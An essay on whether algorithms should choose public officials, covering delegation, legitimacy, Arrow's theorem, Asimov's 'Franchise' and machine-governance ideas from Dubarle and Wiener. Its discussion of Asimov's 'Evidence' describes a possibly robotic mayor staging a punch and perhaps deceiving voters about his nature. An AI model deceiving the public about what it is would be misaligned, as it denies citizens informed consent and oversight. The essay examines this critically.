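# Should Algorithms or Citizens Choose Public Officials?

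## What delegating a public choice to an algorithm means

In a democracy, citizens elect some public officials, elected officials appoint many others, and a lottery picks the members of a few bodies, most familiarly trial juries. The term "political appointment" covers all three methods. Delegation means letting another person or a system make a choice that one is entitled to make oneself. Citizens do this routinely. When they elect a mayor, for example, they also let the mayor pick the heads of the city's departments. It is harder to say whether citizens may hand such choices to an algorithm, which is a step-by-step procedure, usually software, that turns inputs into a decision.

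Delegating public choices to an algorithm became a practical question in September 2025, when the Albanian government announced an AI "minister" that was to award all public tenders, according to Semafor's *Albania appoints first AI minister to oversee public procurement* (2025). *AI, Democracy, and the Importance of Asking the Right Questions* (2021) goes much further and argues for using AI to replace democratic systems with better alternatives. Critics object that a machine's choice would override what citizens want and break the agreement on which their government rests. Testing that objection requires knowing what the machine does, how anyone can tell what citizens want, and where a government's right to rule comes from.

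### Five things a machine might do

Suppose a city needs a chief auditor, who checks its accounts and reports waste and fraud. The city's charter says that residents elect the auditor, and there are three candidates, A, B and C.

Using a model to forecast an election does not delegate the choice to it. If a newspaper feeds polls into a model and predicts that B will be elected auditor, B still loses if enough residents vote for someone else. The city delegates the choice to the model only if it cancels the election and swears in the predicted winner. This is delegation however good the model's predictions are.

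An algorithm might also advise the people who choose. A resident might ask a chatbot which candidate has the best record, or, in a city where the council appoints the auditor, councillors might receive a ranked shortlist from a piece of software. The residents and councillors keep the formal right to choose, but they may no longer be making the choice themselves. A council that has approved the top name on the list for ten years without opening the files has stopped using that right.

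When software chooses an office-holder, that person is still a human being, but the city must appoint whomever the software names. The information the software uses can vary enormously, and Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* describes two designs near the ends of the range. One is "data democracy", an idea from the writer Jamie Susskind, in which a central system infers what people want from their purchases, journeys and searches. In its most automated form, the system would then act on those wants without politicians. The other is algocracy, in which the system follows its own judgement of justice and the common good and gives citizens' preferences only as much weight as that judgement supports.

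Letting software hold an office is different from letting it choose who holds the office. If software were the auditor, it would examine the invoices and issue the findings, but residents could elect it over human candidates without giving up their votes. Objections that software cannot do the job, or cannot be held accountable for doing it badly, are about the auditor rather than the election.

An algorithm could also set the rules of selection, which is the least visible form of delegation. The Berggruen Institute's *When Intelligent Machines Enter Politics* raises the hope that non-partisan algorithms might draw fairer electoral districts. In the auditor's case, a screening program might remove C from the ballot for lack of a certificate. Every resident could then vote freely between A and B, but the program may already have settled the result by excluding C.

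### Two disagreements about democracy

How much this matters depends on what democracy is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* defines it as collective decision making with a kind of equality among the participants at an essential stage. This definition leaves open whether democracy is good. Theorists disagree about how citizens' views should enter a decision and why those views should count.

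On the aggregative view, democracy means measuring citizens' preferences and combining them fairly. An election is then one way to do this, and a fairly crude one, because it happens rarely and a ballot carries little information. A system that learned every resident's ranking of the three candidates might do better, although Lechterman points out that people's online activity may reveal their impulses and vices more than what they value.

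On the deliberative view, public decisions are legitimate only if citizens can first exchange reasons and revise their preferences. A resident might prefer A for auditor because of a rumour about B, then drop that preference after a public hearing. A system that recorded the preference before the hearing would have measured it correctly, but choosing the auditor on that basis would still be illegitimate.

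Instrumentalism is the view that democracy is justified by the results it produces. John Stuart Mill argued that sharing out political power forces rulers to consider the interests of more people. Plato also judged democracy by its results, but he rejected it because he thought ruling takes expertise that most people lack. An instrumentalist would judge the selection software by whether the auditors it picks find more fraud.

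Opponents of instrumentalism think at least part of democracy's value lies in the procedure itself. Some appeal to liberty, arguing that because people's surroundings shape their lives, each person should have a share in controlling those surroundings. Others appeal to public justification, the idea that a law must be justifiable to every citizen through free debate among equals. Their position is close to the deliberative view. A third group appeals to equality, arguing that when people disagree about how to run a shared life, the way to treat nobody as an inferior is to give everyone an equal say. Each argument has problems. The argument from liberty, for example, seems to require unanimity, because an outvoted minority lives under a decision it did not choose.

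### The right to decide, and the power to take it back

Legitimacy gives a government the right to rule. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that it has that right, and the belief can be mistaken. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) complain that writers on automated decisions regularly confuse the two, and they recall that the public thought well of Enron and Volkswagen until the misconduct came out. If most residents trust the software that picks their auditor, the arrangement has perceived legitimacy. Their trust may matter a great deal to whether the arrangement lasts, but it does not show that the software's choice gives anyone a right to the office.

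Authorisation is the act by which those entitled to decide give someone or something the right to decide for them. Stone and Mittelstadt distinguish who may exercise a power from how that person exercises it and for what ends. In their example, a friend is careless with money. You might invest the friend's savings far better, and with the best of intentions, but that would not entitle you to do it. *Digital Technology's Democratic Deficits* (2020), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, sets a more demanding standard, under which the major conditions of social life should result from procedures that people have authorised collectively and that give everyone affected a fair chance of informed influence.

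A public body can authorise a decision without settling every detail. Stone and Mittelstadt note that a parliament licenses insurers without setting each customer's premium. A city council might likewise set the criteria for a good auditor and let software rank the applicants. What the council has authorised then depends on how much the criteria leave open.

Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision and bear its consequences. In a representative democracy, elections, campaign promises and routes of appeal help enforce this duty. Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* describes how a citizen would feel without them, wanting recognition from an automated system and finding no one to confront. If C loses the auditor's post to a program and asks why, the vendor and the council can each refer C to the other, and nobody has a duty to reply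 unless the city has named someone beforehand.

Revocability is the practical ability of those who delegated a choice to take it back. An ordinance may allow the council to switch the software off at any time, but a council that has dismissed its recruitment staff and no longer knows how to assess an auditor will find that hard to do. The University of Kaiserslautern's *New paper on digitization and democracy in Politische Vierteljahresschrift* summarises a related warning that relying on machines only because they perform well prepares the ground for paternalistic power and dependence.

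The social contract is the real or imagined agreement among citizens that gives a government its right to rule. Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau developed the idea in very different directions. In this theory, people should be able to direct their own lives, yet the state makes them obey laws they may dislike. If they have agreed to give up some of their freedom because the arrangement serves their interests, the state's power is an extension of their freedom rather than a violation of it. Real consent has to be informed and voluntary, but few citizens ever sign anything or have a reasonable alternative to living under some state, so many versions of the theory rely on what people would agree to instead of what they did agree to. In the city, the contract would explain why residents who voted for A should accept B as their auditor, because they are bound by the procedure even though they dislike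 its result.

### What the citizens prefer

People who object that an algorithm would ignore the citizens' preference assume that one exists. Each citizen usually has a preference, but the citizens as a group may not have one, even if there are only three of them. Suppose three voters rank the candidates for auditor as follows.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
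| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

In two-way contests, A beats B by two votes to one because voters 1 and 3 prefer A. B beats C by the same margin because voters 1 and 2 prefer B. But voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so C beats A two to one, even though A beats B and B beats C. Whichever candidate takes office, two of the three voters would have preferred the same other candidate.

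The Marquis de Condorcet described this cycle in 1785. Although each voter's ranking is coherent, the majority's preferences don't form a coherent ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* shows that the same thing happens in a large group when a third of its members hold each ranking. This cycle leaves no Condorcet winner, meaning a candidate who beats or ties with every other candidate in two-way contests.

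Two other ways of counting the three voters' rankings produce ties. If only first choices count, each candidate has one vote. If a first place earns two points and a second place one, each candidate has three points. The city could hold the contest in rounds, with the winner of the first round facing the remaining candidate. This produces a winner, but whoever sets the order can pick the auditor without casting a vote. If A meets B first, C wins. If B meets C first, A wins, and if A meets C first, B wins.

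Even without cycles, three reasonable rules can each elect a different auditor from the same votes. Suppose that, of nine voters, four rank the candidates ABC, three rank them CBA and two rank them BCA. If the candidate with the most first choices wins, A is elected with four. If the two leading candidates go to a run-off, B drops out and C defeats A by five to four. If every candidate meets every other, B wins, beating A by five to four and C by six to three.

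"What the citizens prefer" therefore has no definite meaning until someone supplies a counting rule. An algorithm that turns many people's preferences into one appointment must contain such a rule, whether a programmer wrote it out or it is implicit in the target on which engineers trained a model. Somebody chose that rule, just as somebody chose the rule for an ordinary election, which is usually set out in a charter or statute. When the software is bought from a company, it may be harder to find out who chose the rule. Stone and Mittelstadt cite COMPAS, a program that scores defendants for American judges deciding whether to detain them before trial. They argue that it gave its maker, Northpointe, influence over a decision that had belonged to the state.

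One might hope that a cleverer rule would avoid these troubles. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, on certain conditions, none can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) states five of them, each of which looks modest:

- The rule must work whatever rankings the voters happen to have.
- It must always produce a ranking of the candidates, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
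- If every voter prefers one candidate to another, the collective ranking must agree.
- The collective order of any two candidates must depend only on how the voters rank those two, and not on their opinion of a third.
- No single voter may be a dictator, someone whose strict preferences always prevail whatever the others want.

By Arrow's theorem, no rule satisfies all five conditions when there are more than two candidates. Majority voting over pairs fails the second condition, as the cycle shows. The political scientist William Riker's reading of the theorem inspired the view that the idea of government by the will of the people is incoherent. Others reply that demanding all five conditions was a mistake. The theorem does not imply that every election goes wrong.

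More computing power makes no difference, because the proof covers every way of getting from individual rankings to a collective one, whether clerks or computers carry it out. More information might help. Arrow allowed the rule to use only the order in which people rank the candidates, because he saw no sense in adding one person's strength of feeling to another's. The economist Amartya Sen later studied what becomes possible if such comparisons are allowed, and the designers of a system with enough data about the residents might claim that it can make them. They would then have to decide how many mild preferences for A outweigh one strong preference for B, which is again a counting rule. A program that ranks the candidates purely on its own estimate of their merit avoids the problem by not combining preferences, so it could install B even if every resident preferred A.

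### The argument in premises

The objection to appointment by algorithm can now be stated in steps. It has two halves, with a common conclusion.

*Frustrated preferences*

1. Citizens have preferences about who should hold a public office.
2. A political appointment ought to follow those preferences.
3. An algorithm that makes the appointment will sometimes install someone other than the person the citizens prefer.
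4. So appointment by algorithm frustrates citizens' preferences, and is wrong for that reason.

*Broken contract*

5. A government has the right to rule only because of a social contract among its citizens.
6. Under that contract, the right to make political appointments belongs to the citizens and to those whom they have authorised.
7. Citizens have not authorised an algorithm to make political appointments, or cannot do so.
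8. So appointment by algorithm breaks the contract, and an official who takes office in this way has no right to it.

*Conclusion*

9. Citizens, or people they have elected, should make political appointments, and algorithms should not.

The two halves of the argument need separate treatment because either could succeed without the other. If software always installed the auditor whom the residents would have elected, it would frustrate nobody's preference about the auditor, but if the residents had never agreed to the software, the complaint about the contract would be unaffected. If the residents instead adopted the software by a fair vote and then disliked the auditor it gave them, they would have a frustrated preference, and whether they also had a broken contract would depend on premise 7. That premise combines two claims. The first, that citizens have not authorised an algorithm, is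 a matter of fact that may differ from city to city and that a vote could change. The second, that they cannot authorise one, is about what authorisation is, so no vote could make it false.

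## Asimov's "Franchise": a computer elects a government after questioning one voter

Isaac Asimov's short story "Franchise", published in the magazine *If* in August 1955, describes a United States where a computer named Multivac has replaced ordinary elections. On election day in November 2008, Multivac questions one man and works out who would have won every race in the country, and those winners take office. The story is a good first test of the argument about frustrated preferences because Multivac's only task is to determine what the citizens want, not who ought to govern. The officials who run it assume that it succeeds.

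### Norman Muller's day

In "Franchise," Norman Muller is a clerk in Indiana. TV Tropes notes that his father-in-law explains most of how voting has changed. The law professor Daniel Solove quotes part of this explanation on the TeachPrivacy blog. People grew impatient with counting, so engineers built machines that compared the first few votes with earlier votes from the same places and computed the total. Then they built Multivac, which needs only one voter. According to The Forward's *How sci-fi visionary Isaac Asimov foresaw the madness of our forthcoming election*, the government adopted the system to end partisan politics and wasteful spending.

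A secret service agent tells Muller that Multivac has picked him because he is the most representative American, not the smartest, strongest or luckiest. He is legally required to accept. He tells his wife that the responsibility is too great, and he worries that people will blame him if the government turns out badly. He never sees Multivac, which is half a mile long and three storeys high. Officials connect him to equipment in a hospital and warn him that the questions may not make much sense "to you, or even to us". After three hours he can remember only one, about what he thought of the price of eggs, and he had to admit that he did not know the price. The officials swear him to secrecy to make it harder for outsiders to pressure the people who service the machine.

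Nobody asks Muller which candidate he prefers, and he has no strong feelings about either. Multivac already has most of the data it needs to settle the national, state and local races, and it uses him only to check what an official calls "certain imponderable attitudes of mind". His answers might still tip a close race, but only in the way a patient's blood sample might change a doctor's diagnosis. To choose a president, Muller would have to know which answers helped which candidate, which he doesn't, and be free to answer accordingly.

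By the end Muller is proud all the same. In the story's closing words, the citizens have exercised their "free, untrammeled franchise" through him. Both his pride and his earlier dread wrongly assume that he made the decision. In *Data-driven democracy*, Gómez-Reino Cachafeiro and Suárez suspect that the interview exists only to lend legitimacy to a process that would otherwise look inhuman. If so, it lets Americans believe that a citizen voted, although none did. The public might also blame Muller for a result he did not control, while the people who programmed Multivac go unnoticed.

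This is easy to miss partly because "representative" has two meanings. A member of parliament represents voters because they authorised her to act for them. Muller is representative only in the sense that he is typical, and nobody has appointed him to speak for the public. Gómez-Reino Cachafeiro and Suárez point out that a parliament can reproduce a society's differences and then negotiate between them, whereas a government guided by the average citizen ignores anyone who differs from the average.

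### UNIVAC on election night, 1952

Asimov could extrapolate from a real broadcast. On 4 November 1952, the American network CBS used a UNIVAC, a large commercial computer made by Remington Rand, to forecast the presidential election between Dwight Eisenhower and Adlai Stevenson. Eyes of Generation's *Election Night* recounts that the network's news chief and its anchor, Walter Cronkite, were sceptical but thought an "electronic brain" might at least entertain viewers. The computer stayed in Philadelphia, while the reporter Charles Collingwood sat at a mock-up of its console in the New York studio.

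The last polls put Eisenhower ahead, with Stevenson gaining on him. *Battle of the Brains* (Chinoy, 2010) explains that the pollsters were cautious because they had embarrassed themselves in 1948 by predicting that Harry Truman would lose. UNIVAC, by contrast, gave odds of 100 to 1 on Eisenhower with just over 3 million votes counted, according to WGBH's *The Night a Computer Predicted the Next President* (2012). That sample was about 5% of the votes the two men eventually received. UNIVAC predicted 438 electoral votes for Eisenhower and 93 for Stevenson, and the final result was 442 to 89.

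Viewers did not hear this forecast when it came out. Collingwood asked the machine on air for a prediction and got no reply. WGBH thinks the programmers most likely held the forecast back because it looked ridiculous. Bochannek (2012), in *Have you got a prediction for us, UNIVAC?*, finds it unclear whether Remington Rand or CBS withheld it. The team then fed in more returns, and CBS broadcast a milder forecast with odds of 8 to 7 on Eisenhower. According to Vice, the mathematician Max Woodbury soon noticed that he had added an extra zero to the early New York returns. Once he removed it, the odds went back to 100 to 1. After midnight, a Remington Rand representative conceded on air that the machine had been right and its operators wrong.

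People usually retell election night 1952 as the night a computer outdid the experts, which Chinoy calls a "cartoon-like version" in the University of Maryland's *The Dawn of Election Night Computer Forecasting*. His dissertation shows that journalists had long forecast results by comparing early returns with figures from previous years, and that human analysts still did most of the interpreting in 1952. That year, *Collier's* magazine told its readers which counties to watch for a sign of the national result, including Vanderburgh County, Indiana. Asimov's single voter, also from Indiana, serves a similar purpose in the story.

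Woodbury's extra zero matters more for the argument than UNIVAC's success does. In 1952 the slip caused some confusion in a television studio but had no effect on who became president, because officials still counted the votes. In Muller's America, a similar slip could put the wrong person in the White House, and nobody would find out. An election fills an office, but it also tests forecasts of the result. A country that replaces the election with a forecast loses that test, and can then judge the machine only by its record from when people still voted.

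### How one voter could be enough

Asking one voter would be an absurd way to decide an election if the computer relied on ordinary sampling. Suppose that 52% of voters prefer one candidate and 48% prefer her rival. A random sample of 1,000 voters will contain 520 of her supporters on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.52 × 0.48), or about 16. She trails in the sample if it contains fewer than 500 of her supporters, which happens about 10% of the time. She trails about 31% of the time in a sample of 100, and about 3 times in 100,000 in a sample of 10,000. A single random voter picks her rival 48% of the time, so this method would be little better than tossing a coin.

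According to Marginal Revolution's *My Politico piece on Isaac Asimov and the ideologies of the future*, Multivac first estimates the result from economic and political data, then uses one person's answers to fill in social influences that it cannot measure. It does not ask Muller for a preference and attribute that preference to everybody. The officials reason that all Americans are under pressure from what other Americans do and say, so the bent of one mind is enough to reveal the bent of the rest.

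Asimov gives no formula, but a very simple one fits this explanation. Let *b* be a person's usual attitude on some question, which Multivac knows from its records, and let *m* be this year's change in the national mood, which it does not know. A person's attitude today is then

*attitude = b + m*.

Suppose the question is how much rising prices annoy people, on a scale from 0 to 10. If Muller usually scores 3 and his answers today indicate a 5, then *m* is 2. Since *m* was the only missing number, Multivac can add 2 to everybody else's usual score and work out how each of them would vote without interviewing them.

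The trouble is that people also have moods of their own. A more realistic formula is

*attitude = b + m + e*,

where *e* is whatever is peculiar to that person on that day. If Muller scores 5 partly because he slept badly, Multivac will credit the whole country with his bad night. Interviewing 1,000 people would shrink this error by a factor of about 32, the square root of 1,000, as long as their private moods were independent of one another. Picking the most typical American does not shrink it, because a man whose usual opinions are perfectly average can still have an unusual Tuesday. There may not even be a single national mood to find. Dearer eggs annoy shoppers and please farmers, and no interview with one clerk could recover both changes unless the machine already knew how they were related.

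So Multivac's accuracy would have to come almost entirely from its records and its model, with Muller's answers as a final correction. Particle physicists have successfully borrowed the idea, using a single representative data set, which they call an "Asimov data set", in place of many simulated experiments.

Under a real voting rule called random dictator, one person's vote decides an election. Every voter fills in a ballot, an official draws one at random, and the candidate named on it wins. In the race above, the more popular candidate would have a 52% chance of winning. Applied to the nine voters for city auditor in the previous section, the rule would elect A four times in nine, C three times and B twice. Every voter has the same chance of deciding the election, and nobody gains by voting insincerely, since a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then the voter will want it to name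 her real favourite. Over many elections, a minority of 48% would win about 48% of the time, whereas under majority rule it might never win. The drawback is that a candidate whom nearly everyone dislikes can win if the official draws an admirer's ballot.

When an official draws one ballot at random to decide an election, the voter who cast it has chosen the winner, whereas Muller has chosen nothing. The draw also gives everyone an equal chance, while Multivac selects a typical person, so an eccentric might never be called. The power in Asimov's system lies with the model, even though it looks like rule by one random citizen. Members of a citizens' assembly, which a later section covers, are also selected by lot, but they meet, argue and decide.

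### Three ways to frustrate a preference

An automated choice can frustrate citizens' preferences by measuring those preferences wrongly, by locking them in before debate can change them, or by denying many citizens their wish to do the choosing themselves.

Wrong measurement is the most obvious danger. On the day of the 2020 American election, Fortune's *Who will win today's election* (2020) compared several AI forecasts. All favoured Joe Biden, but one predicted a very narrow Electoral College margin, while another, Polly Pollster, predicted an easy win and gave Donald Trump about an 8% chance. Biden won, but if the true chance of an upset was 8%, a country that always swore in the favourite at such odds would install the wrong candidate about once in every twelve elections.

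Ordinary elections also measure preferences badly, because many citizens stay at home and some misread the ballot. A system that could estimate what every adult wanted might come closer to the public's preferences than a vote does. This complaint therefore depends on how the system's errors compare with an election's, and it gets weaker as forecasts improve.

The second complaint is about timing, because candidates normally spend months trying to change people's minds, and this partly shapes the preferences citizens bring to the polls. In Muller's America a candidate has no voters to persuade, although she might still hope to shift the mood that Multivac measures. Nobody has a reason to hold a public hearing like the one that dispelled a rumour in the auditor's case.

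Wanting to help choose an official is also a preference, but about the procedure. A resident may want B as auditor and also want to help decide who gets the job. If software installs B, the resident gets the preferred auditor without having helped decide.

Suppose that Multivac's forecast is perfect, so that it always names the people who would have won. Wrong measurement is then no longer a problem. Premise 3 of the previous section's argument, that the algorithm will sometimes install someone other than the person the citizens prefer, also no longer applies, except where an election would have failed to find that person too. Multivac reproduces the result of whatever counting rule the election would have used, including any errors caused by the rule's faults.

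The complaint about timing is harder to answer, because it depends on which vote the machine forecasts. If it predicts a vote held that morning, it freezes preferences that a campaign might have changed. If it predicts the vote that would have followed a full campaign, it has to work out what the candidates would have said and how the public would have responded. Even if it can, the campaign has not taken place and citizens still hold their earlier opinions, so they may be governed by someone they would have wanted after a campaign but do not want now. The machine cannot satisfy both sets of preferences when they differ, whereas a real campaign changes people's minds before they vote. On the deliberative view, there is a further loss, because the losing side's supporters never heard the reasons that were supposed to make the result acceptable to them.

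Even a perfect forecast would not satisfy citizens' wish to choose their government, because they want control over the result as well as accuracy. An individual citizen may lose very little without a vote, since a single ballot almost never changes the result in an electorate of 61 million, roughly the number who voted for Eisenhower or Stevenson. But citizens together do control the result of an election. If millions of them changed their minds on the way to the polls, someone else would win, whereas the same change an hour after Muller's interview would have no effect.

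A better reply is that not everyone has this wish, and that wishing for something doesn't give a person a right to it. Muller would have been glad to be excused, and his compatriots seem content with the arrangement. Plenty of people would also like to pick the judge who hears their case, and nobody thinks a court wrongs them by refusing. To show that citizens have a claim to choose their officials, and not just a desire to, the argument needs premise 6, from its social contract half, which says that the choice belongs to them. The argument from frustrated preferences can stand by itself against an inaccurate machine, but against a perfect one, much of its remaining force comes from the contract or from the deliberative view.

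### Data democracy

The closest modern counterpart to Multivac is Jamie Susskind's "data democracy", the system described in the previous section, which uses people's behaviour to infer what they want. Quartz's *In the future, Big Data will make actual voting obsolete* shows how much of the necessary data already exists. A supporter of the Republican politician Ted Cruz might sign up for a rally in Google's browser, enter it in a calendar from Google's app store and find the way there with Google's maps. According to Quartz, Google monitors its users on more than 60 platforms and keeps even the email drafts they never send.

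Such a system could work without Norman Muller, the story's single voter. Solove remarks that modern predictions draw on aggregate data, with no final interview of a representative citizen. Dropping the interview removes the absurd part of Asimov's story, but also the only point at which anyone is asked anything.

Lechterman raises the main objection, that behaviour reveals impulses and vices as well as values. A smoker may buy a packet every day and still favour a heavy tobacco tax because she wishes she had never started. A man who drives to work may want the city to charge drivers and spend the money on buses. On a ballot, both can vote for the policy they endorse on reflection. A system based only on their purchases and journeys will infer that they want cheaper cigarettes and wider roads. It can also mistake the reason for an act, since a reporter and a protester will look up directions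 to the Cruz rally just as a supporter does.

Defenders of the idea can answer that people vote on impulse too, and that what they do is sometimes better evidence than what they say, because acting requires some sacrifice, whereas anybody can tell a pollster that they care about the climate. The designers might also train the system to separate considered values from passing temptations. But then they, or the system, must decide which of a person's acts express what she really wants. It may be right to call the cigarettes a lapse and the support for the tax her true view, but that is a judgement about how she should live. The more such judgements a system makes, the less it measures preferences and the closer it moves to algocracy.

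Data democracy would cause two practical problems that Multivac's designers might have recognised. If purchases and searches count as votes, people with a political aim will buy and search to influence the result, making the data less reliable. The secret ballot would also disappear, because the system would need to know each citizen's views to add them together. A personal voting agent trained on one citizen's stated preferences might avoid some of this trouble by asking the citizen first.

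### Three diagnoses of what went wrong

Readers of "Franchise" disagree about what is wrong with Muller's America, and some doubt that Asimov thought much was wrong with it. Asimov Reviews connects the story with his paternalistic attitude towards computers, which he believed could look after people's future more kindly than people do. The Forward instead reads it as showing his impatience with fellow citizens who had let such a system come about.

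Vallor (2017), in *Lessons From Isaac Asimov's Multivac*, also looks to the citizens, but she blames technologists for neglecting them. What she calls the "technocrat's error" is building ever more powerful systems for democratic life without cultivating the habits and virtues people need to use them. Her own targets are Twitter and Facebook, whose designers, she argues, assumed that users would arrive with integrity, empathy and respect for truth. Multivac is an extreme case of the same error, since it takes citizens' attitudes as inputs without giving people a chance to examine or improve them. Vallor's argument strengthens the complaint about timing, because a country that stopped campaigning would lose the practice of debating as well as this year's debate. It is weaker as a defence of elections as they are. The platforms she criticises developed in countries that vote regularly, so voting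 alone evidently does not produce the virtues she wants.

Solove blames faith in predictions and the power they confer. He and Hideyuki Matsumi argue that organisations use algorithmic predictions to control the future rather than understand it. He cites *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which a defendant wanted to see how the COMPAS program had arrived at his high risk score. The developer called its method a trade secret, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the defendant's claim. Asimov's story fits this pattern, since Muller is sworn to secrecy and even the officials do not understand the questions he is asked.

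Solove also relies on the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who hold that technology cannot accurately predict people's social behaviour. Their claim applies better to Loomis than to Multivac. Whether one man will commit another crime depends on chance events that no file records, but in a national vote millions of such events largely cancel out, which is why UNIVAC could come within four electoral votes of the result. Solove's point about control holds even if Multivac is perfectly accurate, because a prediction of how citizens would vote would still become a reason not to let them vote.

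Gómez-Reino Cachafeiro and Suárez, writing in about 2019, ask whether anyone could build Multivac and answer that the AI of their day was not general enough. In their examples, a program could master chess and be useless at draughts, and one trained to tell triangles from hexagons could not recognise a circle as something new. By 2026, a single general-purpose model can translate, classify texts, describe pictures, write software and prove theorems, so a lack of generality is no longer the obstacle. Whether such a model could predict a close election depends less on the range of its skills than on the quality of its information about millions of people.

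Their other technical doubts have held up better. Somebody has to put a political question into a form that a computer can process, and doing so introduces assumptions. UNIVAC's programmers did not expect three-digit odds, so an early printout showed "100 to 1" as "00 to 1", Bochannek reports. Data also describe the past, so a hiring program trained on a company's old decisions will repeat them, and a forecasting model trained on old elections has little relevant data when a new party appears. Neural networks remain hard to interpret, so a defeated candidate who asked why she had lost might get no better answer than Muller did about the eggs.

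Gómez-Reino Cachafeiro and Suárez conclude that AI may support political decisions but should never replace voting as a shortcut. One of their reasons comes from the philosopher John Searle, who argued that running a program is not enough to produce a mind whose thoughts are about anything. They find it hard to imagine a machine in the citizens' role unless it duplicated the causal powers of a human brain. Searle's thesis is much disputed, but their conclusion does not depend on it. Even a machine with all the powers of a human brain could claim at most to be one more citizen, and no citizen may choose the government for all the others. Their stronger reason is that democracy exists to deal with conflicting aims, and the members of a political community are responsible for choosing among them. When Multivac predicts how Americans would have settled a conflict, they no longer do the work of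 settling it themselves.

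## Machines that govern in Wiener, Asimov and Dick

Multivac, the computer in Asimov's "Franchise", picks the politicians and leaves them to govern. Other imaginary machines of the period govern directly, which makes them examples of algocracy. Some of them govern well, so critics need to look beyond bad results and consider who gave the machines power and whether anyone can take it back.

### Dubarle's governing machine

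On 28 December 1948, the French newspaper *Le Monde* published a review of *Cybernetics*, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener's new book about control and communication in animals and machines. The reviewer, Dominique Dubarle, was a Dominican friar with a strong interest in logic. Hardly any true computers existed at the time, and certainly none in France (Triclot, *La machine à gouverner*, 2010), but Dubarle asked whether a state might one day own a *machine à gouverner*, a machine for governing.

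The machine Dubarle imagined would collect figures on production and markets, combine them with knowledge of how people react on average, and calculate what would probably happen next. It would then look for the most favourable decision. Dubarle thought this possible in principle because gunners already had devices that predicted an aircraft's path, and engineers could conceive of a machine that played chess. He treated politics as a game in the sense of the mathematician John von Neumann, in which each player's best move depends on what the others do. The machine would make the state the best-informed player in every such game. The state could then leave everyone else a choice between ruin and cooperation with its plan, without using violence.

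Dubarle saw a serious obstacle in the fact that people react to what happens in the game and so change its rules. His example was the Gallup poll's failure in the American election a few weeks earlier. A forecast can make itself wrong by changing what people do. Suppose that bread will run 4% short if nobody expects a shortage, and that each percentage point of announced shortage makes people hoard enough to add half a point. If the machine announces 4%, the shortage will be 6%. The machine can still get it right by announcing 8%, because 4 plus half of 8 is 8. But if people are more nervous and each announced point adds 1.2 points, no shortage the machine announces will be correct. Announcing 4% produces a shortage of 8.8%, and announcing 8.8% produces one of about 14.6%.

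The machine can avoid this problem by keeping the forecast secret or by relying on people to follow the plan and not hoard. These options correspond roughly to the only two conditions under which Dubarle thought a governing machine could be stable. Either most people don't understand what is going on and skilled players exploit their ignorance, or people have enough goodwill to leave the decisions to a privileged few. Of the two, only goodwill resembles authorisation, since citizens might agree to defer. Dubarle feared a world state in which the "statistical happiness" of the masses depended on deliberate injustice, and he suggested adding some anthropologists and perhaps a philosopher to the teams building the machines.

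### Wiener on the people behind the machine

Wiener quoted the review at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, later revised), a book for general readers, but disagreed about the danger. He thought the machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. It had almost none of a person's independent purpose and could not allow for the enormous variety of human situations. He worried that one person or a group would use such a machine to increase their control over everyone else. He thought political leaders might even do this without the machine, by adopting techniques as narrow and indifferent to human possibilities as if a machine had devised them.

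Wiener believed that both sides in the Cold War were already governing by machine. Groups of officials in Washington and Moscow were making policy by mechanical methods, including game theory, although no single computer made it. He also considered an army or a corporation that uses people as cogs to be a machine, even though its parts are human.

His remark about crudeness applied to the computers of his day and may not apply to later ones. His point about users has lasted better, because a more capable machine gives its operators more power over other people. Lucien Kalfon, a graduate of France's school for senior civil servants, took up this point in 1980, when French computers already held an average of 200 records on each citizen. In a column that Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021) reprints beside Dubarle's review, he wrote that governing machines make their holders more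 effective but not wiser. He added that people still think up the questions, and that anyone who hides behind the machine's answer gives up freedom.

This complicates any claim that citizens have authorised a machine. Suppose the residents of the city in the earlier sections vote to let software choose their auditor, and the mayor's staff decide which records the software sees. The residents have authorised a procedure, but the staff hold much of the power.

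Wiener allowed that a machine's choices could surprise its owners. A machine that cannot learn follows its instructions completely literally, like the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's story, which grants a father's wish for money through compensation for his son's death. A machine that can learn is more like a genie let out of a bottle, because it may make decisions that its owners would not have made or cannot accept. In either case, Wiener held, people who hand a decision to a machine remain responsible for it.

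### "Evidence": a mayor who may be a robot

Isaac Asimov published "Evidence" in 1946 and included it in *I, Robot* (1950). In the story, Stephen Byerley, a prosecutor, is running for mayor. Francis Quinn, a political operator, claims that the candidate is a robot, built by the real Byerley after a car accident left him disfigured and unable to walk. Only human beings may stand for office, so proof would end the campaign.

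Robots in these stories cannot break the Three Laws of Robotics. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the other two. Susan Calvin, a psychologist who specialises in robots, sees that Byerley would prove himself human by breaking a law, but that keeping them all would not prove him a robot, since a very good man might do the same.

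At a hostile rally, a heckler dares Byerley to hit him, and Byerley does. Calvin tells a reporter that Byerley is human, and Byerley wins the election. He later admits to her that his own staff spread the rumour that he could not hit anyone, hoping someone would challenge him. Calvin replies that a robot can hit a man without breaking the First Law if the "man" is really another robot. Nobody learns whether Byerley was a robot, because he has his body destroyed when he dies.

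The voters authorised Byerley in a contested election. But if he was a robot, they believed they were electing a man because he had staged a punch to convince them. Their consent would then have been uninformed on the question everybody was asking, so the election does little to show that citizens can authorise a machine.

Calvin would have welcomed a robot mayor. She says the laws would make him incapable of tyranny, corruption or prejudice. When Byerley objects that no robot's brain has ever matched a human one, she answers that he would have advisers, as human leaders do. She also expects him to step down after a decent term, because it would hurt people to learn that a robot had ruled them. She means this as reassurance, but if the truth would hurt people, the law that prevents him from being a tyrant may also require him to deceive voters about what he is.

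Residents can still see what their mayor does and vote him out if they dislike it, but they cannot remove him for being a machine because they don't know that he is one.

### "The Evitable Conflict": Machines that protect themselves for our good

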